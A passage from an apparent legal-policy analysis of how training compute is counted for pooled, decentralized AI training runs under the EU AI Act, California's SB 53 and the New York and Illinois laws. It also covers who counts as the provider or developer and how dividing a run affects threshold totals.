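The pool would pass the indicative 10^23 figure after about 30 hours and finish at 7.2 × 10^24 operations, 72 percent of the 10^25 threshold. That much compute would train a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens (6 × (2 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24).

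The annex suggests a different calculation for mixed hardware. It has the provider average the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type, and then enter one utilization figure for the whole pool. It gives no weights for utilization. If the coordinator weights both by the number of chips, the result is as follows:

average peak speed = (2,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 + 10,000 × 1.65 × 10^14) / 12,000 ≈ 3.02 × 10^14

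average utilization = (2,000 × 30% + 10,000 × 20%) / 12,000 ≈ 21.7%

C = 12,000 × 7,776,000 × 3.02 × 10^14 × 0.217 ≈ 6.1 × 10^24

This is 15 percent below the group-by-group total. The consumer cards make up five-sixths of the chips but only 45 percent of the pool's peak speed, so counting chips gives their low utilization too much weight. Weighting utilization by peak speed gives an average of 25.5 percent and the correct total of 7.2 × 10^24. The chip-weighted method gives too low a total whenever the faster chips also have higher utilization, which is likely in a pool that mixes data-center servers with home computers.

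Suppose the consumer cards leave on day 90 and the H100s continue for another 60 days, adding 3.1 × 10^24 operations. The group-by-group total rises to about 1.03 × 10^25, and the model crosses the EU threshold on about day 145. With the chip-weighted averages for the first 90 days, the total would be only 9.2 × 10^24, and the model would appear to stay below the threshold.

No contributor comes close to the threshold alone. If each H100 owner supplies one server with eight chips, a server performs about 3.1 × 10^22 operations in 150 days, or 0.3 percent of 10^25. A single consumer card performs about 2.6 × 10^20 in its 90 days. Even someone who owned all 2,000 H100s would have performed only 7.7 × 10^24 operations.

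Real pools change much more often than this one. Under the annex, a provider whose hardware changes may apply the formula to each period with a constant number of chips and add up the results. Pluralis-8B's pool changed about once every 45 minutes, which would mean well over a thousand periods. It is simpler to calculate each machine's total from its own hours, speed and utilization, and then add up the totals. This gives the same result without any averaging.

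### The 30 percent margin

Under the guidelines, a provider may report an estimate if, in its best judgment, the true total is within 30 percent of the reported figure. The provider must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. If it reports 9.2 × 10^24 operations, the true total could be anywhere from 6.4 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. With this margin, the true total could exceed the threshold whenever the reported figure is above about 7.7 × 10^24.

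The annex gives no rule for cases where a provider honestly estimates a total below 10^25 but the true total is above it. The provider could argue that the margin of error protects it, because it followed the Commission's method and met its standard of accuracy. It could add that the margin would be of little use if any error within it could still put a provider in breach.

The opposing argument is stronger, because Article 51 ties the presumption to the amount of computation, and non-binding guidelines cannot raise a threshold in the Act. The margin describes how precise an estimate has to be. It doesn't entitle a provider to pick the most convenient figure in the range, particularly as the estimate must reflect the provider's best judgment. In the example, a coordinator with separate utilization figures for the H100s and the consumer cards could hardly defend reporting 9.2 × 10^24. A coordinator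 with only a rough average for the whole pool would have a better excuse.

SB 53 has no margin at all, so a developer near 10^26 has to decide for itself how much uncertainty it can accept.

### Rejected and lost updates

Pools discard work for many reasons. A contributor may lose its connection before sending an update, or send it after the round has closed. A validator may reject an update as faulty. A coordinator that limits the number of updates per round, as Covenant AI did, may have to leave some out. If training becomes unstable, the coordinator may go back to a saved version of the model and discard all the work done since.

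Compute spent on updates that never reached the shared model arguably should not count. The European Commission's general rule covers compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and these updates contributed nothing to them. The annex also excludes failed experiments in synthetic data generation when the developer discards the results. The argument is stronger for the 10^23 test, which counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates.

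But the recital refers to activities *intended* to enhance capabilities, and contributors train with that intention whether or not their updates are merged. The annex's architecture-based formula also multiplies by the number of passes "made during training", without deducting passes whose results were discarded. The example of the 100 synthetic samples closely fits some rejected updates. If a coordinator collects 30 updates and merges the best 20, it needed all 30 to identify those 20.

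Whether an unused update counts is best decided by why it went unused. Updates rejected after a comparison should count toward the 10^25 threshold, because the comparison improved the model. Updates lost to a broken connection are closer to waste, since the model would have been no worse if the machine that computed them had been switched off. The recital's wording still supports counting them, and a cautious coordinator would do so. If a contributor made up an update without doing any training, there are no training operations to count.

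Steps that the coordinator reverses after a failure are harder to classify. They arguably meet even the narrow test because they changed the parameters, although none of those changes remain in the final model. Including them seems the better reading, since they were part of the attempt to train this model.

California's statute includes "computing for the original training run" in its total. In the ordinary sense of those words, this covers the computing spent on lost updates. A developer could argue that a model is "trained using" only the operations that shaped it, but that reading would deduct work from a run that the statute appears to count as a whole.

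Near a threshold, counting or omitting a small amount of lost work can determine whether a run reaches it. The 150-day pool performed 1.03 × 10^25 operations, and leaving out 2.5 percent of them would bring the total down to 10^25. The choice of formula can determine whether rejected work counts without anyone noticing. Applying 6PD to the tokens behind merged updates excludes all rejected work, while multiplying machine hours by measured utilization includes it. A coordinator should state which method it used, since the notification to the Commission must describe how the provider arrived at its figure.

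### Work repeated for checking

When contributors are strangers, someone has to check that they trained on the data they received. A validator can repeat part of the work and compare the results, or run the model on sample text before and after applying an update to see whether the update helps.

The annex excludes compute spent on "purely diagnostic processes" and gives model evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as examples. A spot check that only determines whether a contributor gets paid fits this description well, because the validator discards the repeated calculation and the check doesn't change the model.

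A check that determines which updates enter the model is harder to exclude, because it improves the model by keeping bad updates out, and the word "purely" limits the exclusion. Selecting good updates also resembles selecting good synthetic examples. However, the annex's example of the 100 samples concerns the compute used to *generate* them and does not mention the compute used to grade them. The Commission also excludes ordinary evaluations, even though they influence a developer's choices. The text supports either reading, though the exclusion of evaluations slightly favors leaving the checks out.

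If the validator's repeated calculation itself goes into the merged update, the exclusion no longer applies, because the work has contributed directly to a parameter update, just as a second pass over the same text does.

The number of operations that checking adds depends on the kind of check. Repeating a tenth of the 90-day pool's training in full would add about 7 × 10^23 operations. A check that needs only one forward pass over the same text would add a third as many, because the backward pass accounts for two-thirds of training operations. Neither check would bring the 90-day run to the threshold, and either would fit within the 30 percent margin. For the longer run, checks could matter as much as rejected updates.

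SB 53 has no exclusion for diagnostic work. A regulator could argue that validation is part of the computing for the training run, because an open pool cannot train safely without it. A developer could answer that checking a model's training is not training it. Cryptographic proofs might also count, because they rely mainly on integer arithmetic and the statute counts integer operations. But the statute's definition covers computing power used to train the model, and generating a proof changes no parameters.

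Merging the updates also takes arithmetic, which directly changes the parameters and clearly counts, but the amount is negligible. Averaging 20 updates to a model with 72 billion parameters takes roughly 1.4 × 10^12 additions, while the training behind 20 such updates to Covenant-72B took about 10^20 operations.

### Operations that yield less capability

A model learns less from each operation when the machines training it synchronize infrequently. Extrapolation from DiLoCo suggests that a pooled run of 10^25 operations trains a model only as well as a centralized run of 3.7 × 10^24, so a coordinator might want to report the smaller figure.

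Article 51 sets a limit on the amount of computation and does not adjust for efficiency, so an operation that taught the model only a little still counts in full. There is some argument for counting such operations at less than their full compute, because the threshold is a proxy for capability, the general rule refers to compute that contributed to capabilities, and a large part of the pool's compute achieved little. But even these operations contributed something. Centralized runs also differ in efficiency, and a developer that uses poor data or an outdated training method must still count all of its compute.

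Waiting for exchanges lowers utilization and therefore the count for each day of training. Infrequent exchanges also make the model learn less well, but this does not reduce the count.

After the count, a provider can still argue that its model is less capable than the total suggests. Under *Article 52*, it may submit arguments with its notification that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The guidelines tell providers to include actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advise them to describe the training techniques. The European Commission will also consider how far the total exceeds the threshold. A pooled model trained with 1.03 × 10^25 operations would have a good case if its test scores matched those of a model from a much smaller centralized run. However, the provider has to supply the evidence, and the added duties apply while the Commission considers it. SB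 53 has no comparable procedure.

### The duty to notify the Commission

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how it was estimated. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model and may impose a fine. In a pooled run, it may be unclear who the provider is, and the timing is difficult even when everyone agrees who it is.

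The two-week deadline is based on the assumption that developers plan ahead. The Act's recital 112, which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines, describes training as involving the "upfront allocation of compute resources", so providers can know before training ends whether they will meet the threshold. The Commission wants an estimate before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the provider has to keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use.

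In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose a similar moment for notification, when a developer commits resources to pre-training. They add that the rules need to clarify what counts as reasonable certainty that a model will exceed the threshold.

A company that has reserved 16,000 chips for six months has made such a commitment. An open pool may have no equivalent moment, because contributors offer machines for as long as it suits them and the coordinator may have no contract to keep them. In the example, 40 percent more hardware than planned would take the 90-day run just past 10^25. If participation fell, the run could end far below that.

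In the 150-day version, the deadline for notice could fall after training ends. At the start, the coordinator plans for 90 days and estimates 7.2 × 10^24 operations, so it does not have to notify. If the H100 owners firmly agree on day 90 to stay for another 60 days, the coordinator knows that the model will meet the threshold and has until day 104 to notify. But if they renew their offer week by week, it could claim that it knew only when the total reached 10^25, on about day 145. The deadline would then be day 159, nine days after training ended.

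The guidelines leave less room for this than the article alone does. Under them, a provider may have to notify before training is complete if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. A coordinator whose contributors had renewed every week for a month would find it hard to deny that a few more renewals were likely. But nobody has defined how likely the model must be to meet the threshold, and compute totals are much more uncertain for pools than for data centers.

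A pooled run's total can be predictable even when participation is uncertain. Under the 6PD formula, the count depends on model size and the number of tokens, and a coordinator can fix both in advance. Covenant AI, for example, made up for low participation by training longer until it reached its token target. A project that works this way can forecast its operations quite well, even if it cannot predict when it will finish. It can also limit how many machines it admits, or stop at a set number of tokens. Recital 112's premise fits such a project reasonably well, but it fits badly when a pool has no fixed target and continues for as long as people keep contributing.

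SB 53 requires no notice when a model crosses 10^26 operations, but it raises a related problem because its definition of a frontier developer depends partly on how much compute a person intends to use. An open-ended pool may have no intended final size, so its status could remain unclear until it has performed the operations. The California Legislature has told the Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly review of the definitions, how far people can determine before training whether the law will cover them. The Legislature wants earlier and simpler determinations where possible, but the present definition allows neither for an open-ended pool.

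## Who is the developer when many owners supply the hardware?

In most pooled runs the legal developer is probably the coordinator, even if it owns none of the hardware. Under the EU AI Act, the duties fall on whoever has the model developed and releases it in the EU under its own name. Under California's SB 53, they fall on a person who started the training and used more than 10^26 operations, which a coordinator can do on other people's machines. It is much less certain who the developer is when several participants share control or nobody is in charge.

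### Counting by model and counting by person

A law can count training compute by model, adding up all the operations used to train it regardless of who owned the chips, or by person, adding up only the operations that one developer used. The two totals are the same for a company that trains alone.

Counting operations by model and counting them by owner can give very different results for a pool. Suppose the pool of H100s and consumer cards in the earlier example were ten times as large, so that its 150-day run reached 1.03 × 10^26 operations. The run would pass California's threshold when counted by model. If the law instead credited each owner with only the operations its own machines performed, no owner would pass the threshold, not even one who owned all 20,000 H100s.

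The EU threshold counts by model, while SB 53 counts by both model and developer. The text published by the California Legislature defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of who performed them. It defines a frontier developer as a person who trained such a model, or initiated its training, and who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. A model could therefore be a frontier model without having a frontier developer. Because the duties belong to the developer, nobody would then have to publish a transparency report about the model.

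Many companies train on rented chips, and in ordinary language they are the ones using those chips, since they choose the model and the data and run their own programs on them. Hardware ownership therefore can't determine who used the computing power. Suppose a laboratory owns no chips and rents 6,000 H100s from each of three cloud companies for 180 days. At 40 percent utilization, each company's chips perform about 3.7 × 10^25 operations, and the run totals 1.1 × 10^26. If ownership determined use, the laboratory would have used no computing power and each cloud company would be below the threshold, so any laboratory could escape the law by renting.

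The California Legislature's earlier *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, defined a developer as the person that performs a model's initial training. Renting out chips did not make the operator of a large computing cluster a developer, but operators had separate duties, such as assessing whether a prospective customer intended to train a model covered by the bill. Most contributors to a pool would not have had these duties either, because they applied only to clusters with internal connections of over 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, roughly that of 100,000 H100s.

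Unlike a cloud company, a contributor usually chooses which model to support, may have no contract with the coordinator, and can often leave whenever it likes. These differences make a contributor look a little more like a partner in the project, but whether they matter depends on how each law defines the developer.

### The provider under the EU AI Act

Under Article 3(3) of the AI Act, which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines, a provider is an individual, company, public authority, agency or "other body" that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. It need not charge for the model. Compute determines the model's class, but the duties fall on whoever releases it, regardless of who owned the chips or how many operations each participant performed.

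The Commission illustrates the definition with several examples. If one organization commissions a model from another and then releases it, the first organization is the provider. If a developer uploads its model to a repository that someone else hosts, the developer, not the host, is the provider.

The Commission's example closest to a pooled run is a collaborative or consortium that has different individuals or organizations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market. The coordinator is usually the provider, but the collaborative or consortium itself might be, and the Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment. The Commission does not suggest that each contributor could be a provider, so supplying part of the work is probably not enough to make someone one. The example gives no criteria for choosing between the coordinator and the consortium. Judging from Article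 3(3), whose name is on the model and who has the power to decide on its release should matter most.

A model is placed on the market when someone first makes it available in the EU. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free, so a pool can't avoid the Act merely by giving its model away. The Commission's examples include uploading a model to a public repository and building it into a chatbot on a website. Purely internal use can also count if it is essential for providing a service to others or affects people's rights in the EU.

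But a volunteer project could argue that its release is not part of any commercial activity. A footnote to the guidelines offers some support. In it, the Commission explains why it changed the figure for general-purpose models that it had proposed in its public consultation. Several of its earlier examples had used less than 10^23 operations, but the Commission considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research. This explains the Commission's choice of number and does not exempt anyone. A project that pays contributors in tradable tokens, or whose coordinator sells services based on the model, would have a weaker case than a university group.

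The definition also creates a timing problem. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, so under a literal reading, a pool that is still training has no provider. Yet the Commission may expect notice before training is complete that the model will pass 10^25 operations. This early deadline makes sense only if it also applies to someone who intends to release the model, so a coordinator with that intention should assume that it already has the duty to notify.

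The Act applies to providers wherever they are established, so moving the project abroad doesn't exempt it. A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorized representative in the EU before releasing a model there, although some open-source models are exempt from this requirement. A coordinator can, however, release its model elsewhere and clearly and unequivocally exclude the EU. If another company then builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider.

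### Who counts as a person under SB 53

SB 53's chapter on frontier models does not define "person." The term must include companies, because a frontier developer can have affiliates and annual revenue. It is unclear whether the term also includes a loose group of contributors who train one model together.

One argument for including such a group comes from the general provisions of California's Business and Professions Code, which contains this chapter. Under section 16, the singular includes the plural, both in Justia's *2009 California Business and Professions Code* (2009) and in the more recent text in Counsel Stack's *California § 16* (2026). "A person" who has used enough computing power can then also mean "persons" who have. If five universities each perform 2.4 × 10^25 operations for one model, together they have used 1.2 × 10^26.

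The plural, though, could mean persons who together used that much computing power or persons who each used that much, and none of the five universities did so alone. The code's general provisions also do not apply when the context requires a different reading, and here the context favors separate totals. When the Legislature wanted to combine figures from several entities, it did so expressly, by adding the revenue of a developer's affiliates to the developer's own. It combined only revenue, and only among entities under common control.

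Legislators have also explicitly included groups in other California texts. SB 1047's definition of a person ended with any "group of persons acting in concert". Another chapter of the same code, on licensed contractors, covers individuals, firms and other organizations "or any combination thereof", according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 7025*. Senator Wiener authored both SB 1047 and SB 53, so a court could infer that SB 53 left out groups deliberately. That inference is only moderately strong, because drafters sometimes drop a definition just to shorten a bill.

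A regulator could respond that a clause near the end of AGORA's copy of SB 53 requires courts to construe the law liberally to achieve its purposes. If the law exists to make the most powerful models transparent, a reading that leaves one of them without a developer seems to defeat that purpose. But the Legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Its findings acknowledge that such companies' models may become dangerous in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A court could infer from this that the Legislature knew the law had gaps and meant to fill them itself.

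If the contributors' work were added up and each contributor became a frontier developer once the pool passed 10^26 operations, the owner of a single server would have to publish a report on a model it neither designed nor released. The owner could not have known this when it joined, because its status would depend on how many others took part. Treating the group as one developer would avoid these problems, but the definition that would have allowed this is missing.

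SB 53 probably does not let a regulator add up the compute of independent contributors with no common organization. If they have formed a company or association to train the model, the regulator does not need to add anything up, because the organization is plausibly a person itself and it used all the compute.

### The coordinator as the person who used the compute

If a pool has a coordinator, the contributors' totals may not need to be added together either, because the coordinator can be the one person who used all the compute. The coordinator starts the run, which fits the words "initiated the training of". It also supplies the program that runs on the contributors' machines and receives the results. Its position is close to that of the laboratory with three cloud suppliers.

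The coordinator could object that it never controlled the machines, and that the contributors used their own hardware and donated the results. Unlike a cloud customer, it has no contractual right to the chips, and contributors decide each day whether to take part. This objection has some force for a project that only publishes software and invites others to run it, but much less for a coordinator that assigns the data, sets the training schedule and decides which updates to merge. SB 53 requires use of computing power, and in the ordinary sense a person can use something borrowed even if the lender can take it back at any time.

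Under the words "intends to use", a coordinator that starts training with a plan for 1.2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day, even if most contributors have yet to join. If it plans only 5 × 10^25 operations but participation is higher than expected, it becomes a frontier developer when the total passes 10^26.

### The $500 million revenue test

The $500 million revenue threshold for large developers applies to gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. Lending a server to a training run doesn't create any of these relationships, so contributors' revenue normally doesn't count. A rich company could supply most of a pool's hardware without making the project a large developer, as long as it didn't control the coordinator.

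Amendments raised the test's revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million and introduced a simpler transparency report for developers below it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A pooled project above 10^26 operations whose coordinator has revenue below the limit would be subject to the rules in the middle column below, but not those in the right column.

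| Subject | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and contact details | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No further duty |
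| Risks from internal use | None | Send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months |
| Public statements | No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Also none about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against covered employees | Also an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalties | None under SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |

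The last row considerably weakens the middle column, because the Attorney General can seek SB 53's civil penalties only from large developers. A small coordinator that failed to publish its report would face no penalty under the act. Employees can still sue over retaliation, and a court can order the developer to stop. But the protection against retaliation covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Amendments removed contractors, according to the committee's analysis. Volunteers aren't employees either, so the people best placed to notice a problem in a pooled run may have no protection under these provisions.

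Tokens make the revenue test harder to apply because SB 53 does not define gross revenue or explain how to value tokens that a project issues or receives. A coordinator whose tokens rose sharply in price could be wealthy and still argue that it had almost no revenue. California's officials can't fix gaps like this by regulation, because the amendments also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

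### New York and Illinois

New York's law defines a frontier developer in the same words as California's SB 53, but it also specifies who counts as a person, which SB 53 leaves open. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a person can be an individual, a company, an association or a "group of persons acting in concert". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed this amendment on 27 March 2026.

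Under this definition, a regulator could treat a pool as one person and count all its operations if it showed that the contributors acted in concert. Running the same software to train the same model is good evidence of a common plan. But a contributor that joined only for the payment and had no contact with the others could argue that it had only sold computing time. The law also does not specify which member of a group must publish the report.

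Treating the group as the developer could also affect the revenue test. If the group's revenue includes everything its members earn, one large company could make the pool a large developer. Few pools would qualify if only income from the project counted. The definition allows both readings, but counting only the project's income seems more sensible because a member's unrelated sales don't add to the project's resources.

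The revenue test was a late change. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of large developers. Under a compute-based test, a pool with a very large run and almost no income could have had all the duties.

New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so even one contributor there might bring a pooled model under it. The law exempts accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, as well as Empire AI, a research consortium. SB 53 has no similar exemption for universities.

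Illinois's definitions are close enough to California's that a coordinator should have the same status in both states. Whether Illinois could combine independent contributors depends, as in the other two states, on whether a group can count as a "person".

### Four arrangements

The known pooled runs are far below 10^25 operations, so neither the European Commission nor California's Attorney General has yet had to rule on one above the higher thresholds. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 2027. In the EU, a dispute could already arise over the duties for ordinary general-purpose models, because Covenant-72B passed 10^23 operations and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The consortium example is general guidance and does not settle any actual case.

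The conclusions in the table below are therefore inferences from the wording of the laws. They assume a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and a commercial release in the EU.

| Arrangement | Provider in the EU | Frontier developer under SB 53 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool run by a company | The company | The company | Very little |
| Token-paid network with a coordinating company | The company, if it releases the model under its own name | Probably the company | Whether it "used" machines that it did not rent directly |
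| Consortium of institutions | Usually the coordinator, possibly the consortium | The consortium if it is a legal entity, otherwise perhaps the lead institution | Whether the members' compute adds up |
| Network with no coordinator | Possibly the group, or a company that brings the model into the EU | Perhaps whoever launched the run, perhaps nobody | Whether anyone fits either definition |

Pluralis-8B is a good example of a model trained on a pool run by a company, because Pluralis decided which machines could join and merged their work itself. A company that kept this much control over a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and released the result could hardly deny that it had developed the model or used the compute. Its contributors would be suppliers under both laws. An exception might be a contributor that performed more than 10^26 operations on its own machines and also helped direct the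 training, because it could meet SB 53's definition without anyone else's compute.

Covenant AI coordinated the training of Covenant-72B through the Bittensor blockchain, a network that pays participants in tokens. If the company placed the model on the EU market under its own name, it is the provider, and the duties for general-purpose models probably apply. The model is far too small for SB 53, so the question for California is how the law would apply if the company organized a much larger run in the same way.

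Such a company would probably be the frontier developer, because it initiated the training and the participants' machines did the work it specified. Choosing which updates to merge is also strong evidence of control. Neither law's definition depends on the method of payment, though the company could argue that it hired nobody because participants registered on a public blockchain and received tokens under preset rules. Token rewards may even help a regulator, because they make the arrangement look like buying computing time and make it harder to deny that the release was commercial.

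The blockchain is a poor candidate for developer because it registers participants and distributes rewards, much as an online marketplace does, and its maintainers may have no influence on the model. Owning tokens shouldn't make someone a developer either. But if one holder could control the coordinating company through its tokens, that holder might be an affiliate, in which case the holder's revenue would count toward the $500 million.

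The Commission's example almost exactly matches a consortium of institutions. If one institution manages the project and releases the model, it will usually be the provider. If the members decide jointly and publish under the consortium's name, the provider is more likely to be the consortium, which the words "other body" in Article 3(3) may cover even if it has no separate legal form. Universities that release a model purely for research could still argue that they did not do so in the course of a commercial activity.

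SB 53 is harder to apply here because equal partners may have no coordinator who used all the compute. If the five universities with 2.4 × 10^25 operations each set up a nonprofit company to run the training, that company used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is the frontier developer. If they only sign an agreement and vote on decisions, each can argue that it stayed below the threshold. The regulator would then have to show that the agreement created an association, or win the argument about the plural.

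New York's law could apply more easily to the five universities, since partners with a written agreement clearly act in concert. However, its definition of a person ends with nongovernmental organizations, so public universities could dispute that it covers them. The academic exemption would also protect any members that are accredited New York universities doing research.

Oddly, the revenue test can place fewer duties on a joint project than on one of its members acting alone. Five universities with $2 billion each in annual revenue could create a nonprofit that none of them controls. None would be an affiliate, so the nonprofit would be an ordinary frontier developer, exempt from the safety framework. Any one of the universities would have the full set of duties if it trained the model itself.

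In a **network with no coordinator**, participants run open-source software that assigns data, checks updates and merges them automatically. No such network existed when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025. Someone would still have to write the software and start the run, but they might have no further role.

Under SB 53, the best candidate for frontier developer is whoever launched the run. That person initiated the training and, if the announced plan was for 1.2 × 10^26 operations, arguably intended to use that much computing power. But the launcher may have intended only that strangers would use their own machines, which may not meet the requirement that the developer "use" the computing power. Programmers who only published the software fit the definition even less well. If the launcher doesn't qualify and the contributors' compute can't be combined, the model has no frontier developer,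 and a company that only hosts it later doesn't become one.

The EU has more options. A regulator could treat the participants as a collaborative, although it would then need someone to send the documents to and to fine. It could also look for a company that offers the model in the EU. Article 3(3) doesn't obviously fit a company that neither developed the model nor had it developed. But the Commission already treats such a company as the provider when the original developer has excluded the EU market, and it might do the same when nobody can identify the original developer.

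## What happens to the count when a run is divided?

Dividing a run rarely lowers a model's total in the EU, because the Commission counts the training behind any weights (parameters) that end up in the model. The main exception is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. But even if a model is above a threshold, division can mean that nobody has to comply, and this is more likely under the American state laws.

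### Compute structuring and ordinary division

Compute structuring means dividing a training run into parts so that each part stays below a reporting or regulatory threshold. Kryś and colleagues describe a malicious actor who splits a training run into smaller workloads and executes them in parallel with different cloud providers. Pooled projects also divide their work, but usually because no participant has enough hardware to do it all. Many projects start from a model that someone else has trained, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-2.

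The EU's counting rules and SB 53's definitions don't depend on why a developer divided a run, so an honest pool and an evader with the same arrangement get the same total. Intentions can still matter indirectly, because groups that planned a division together are more likely to count as a single developer.

California's vetoed SB 1047 did take motive into account. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill's June text, describes a clause that would have required courts to disregard the formal separation between companies that arranged their corporate structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability". The clause concerned who would pay for violations and did not change the count of operations.

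It is unclear whether or how often structuring happens. Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training makes it much more feasible, but they are uncertain how likely anyone is to attempt it, and their discussion includes no actual case. The best-known pooled runs did not need to be divided to stay below the higher thresholds, because each was far below them even when counted as a single run.

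| Form of division | EU total for the 10^25 threshold | SB 53 total |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel shares of one run | All shares included | All shares included for the model, but a developer must have used more than 10^26 operations itself |
| A later stage by another group | Earlier training included | Earlier training probably included for the model, but probably not for the later group |
| Separate models merged into one | Training of all the merged weights included | Not mentioned |
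| A model distilled from a parent model | Parent's training excluded, but generating private training text included | Not mentioned |

### Parallel shares of one run

Under the annex to the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that creates a model by merging or averaging weights must count the compute used to train all the weights it combined. The coordinator of a low-communication run therefore can't treat the copies that contributors train separately between exchanges as many small models, each with its own total.

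Most low-communication software averages the changes to the weights and not the weights themselves, but this makes no real difference. Suppose a weight has the value *w* at the start of a round and contributor *i* changes it by *d*ᵢ. Then

average of (*w* + *d*ᵢ) = *w* + average of *d*ᵢ

Averaging the finished copies gives the same result as adding the average change to the shared model. A second optimizer may then enlarge or shrink that change, but the new weights still come from everyone's training.

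Dividing a run among several cloud providers does not reduce the total either, because the EU counts compute by model and, in California, a company counts as using the chips it rents. Splitting the run this way could only make the total harder for others to see.

California's rules are still hard to apply to independent partners with no coordinator. Illinois handles this case the same way New York does. Under its *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted version of SB 315, a person can be a "group of persons acting in concert", so a regulator could try to treat partners with a joint plan as one developer and count all their operations.

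### Successive stages by different groups

A run can also be divided in time, when one group trains a model and another continues training it from its weights. Under the annex, a provider that starts from existing weights must count the compute used to train them. A pool that downloads an open model therefore adds its own operations to that model's total.

Whether the pool has any duties is a separate question. The AI Act does not specify when a downstream modifier, someone who further trains another provider's model, becomes a provider. The European Commission's guidelines limit this to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their indicative criterion is that the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

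The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more operations in a larger model. With a fixed number of operations, developers could make only small changes to large models before becoming providers, but very extensive changes to small ones. If a dense model keeps the same number of parameters, the criterion comes down to a comparison of tokens:

6 × *P* × new tokens > ⅓ × 6 × *P* × original tokens

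The parameter count (*P*) cancels out, so the modifier becomes a provider when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its modification and the data it used. But if the original model was already in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission's reason is that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risks.

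The criterion applies only to someone distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. A coordinator therefore can't divide responsibility by planning a run in three stages and assigning each stage to a different group. All three groups are developing the coordinator's model, so their compute counts toward a single total. In doubtful cases, the Commission considers control over the weights an important factor.

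The guidelines are unclear about longer chains of independent groups. Suppose developer A trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, then group B adds 1.8 × 10^24 and group C adds 2.3 × 10^24. The total is 1.01 × 10^25. If the "original model" is the version that C received, one third of its compute is 2.6 × 10^24, so C is not a provider. If it is A's model, one third is 2 × 10^24, so C is a provider.

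The words "original provider" support the second reading, because the second group never became a provider. But the criterion is supposed to measure how much a modifier changed the model, which supports comparing the modifier's work with the version it started from.

### A modification that crosses the EU threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 19 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10^24 operations, and releases it as an open model. A pool with no connection to the company then trains it on another 6 trillion tokens, adding about 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

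cumulative total = 8 × 10^24 + 2.5 × 10^24 = 1.05 × 10^25

one third of the original = 8 × 10^24 / 3 ≈ 2.67 × 10^24

The modified model is above 10^25 operations, so under the AI Act it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. However, the pool added less than one third of the original compute, so the criterion does not make the pool a provider. The company is the provider of the original model, which was below the threshold, and took no part in the later training. On these figures alone, nobody has systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

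This result is possible only if the original model used more than 7.5 × 10^24 operations, because an addition of at most one third brings the total to at most four thirds of the original. The pool is also close to the limit. If the pool had trained on about half a trillion more tokens, it would have added 2.7 × 10^24 operations and become the provider of a model with systemic risk.

#### When the original compute is unknown

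The guidelines set a fallback limit for modifiers that cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. If the original model has systemic risk, the limit is one third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

The company's model is not in the systemic-risk class, so the lower limit would apply. The pool's addition is 75 times that limit, so the pool would be a provider. It would have duties because it didn't know the original figure, even though it had done the same training as before.

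The pool can probably avoid this result, because the fallback applies only if the pool cannot estimate the compute. Anyone can count the parameters of an open model. If the company has also published the number of tokens, the 6PD formula gives the compute. If not, the pool might still estimate it from the company's hardware and training time.

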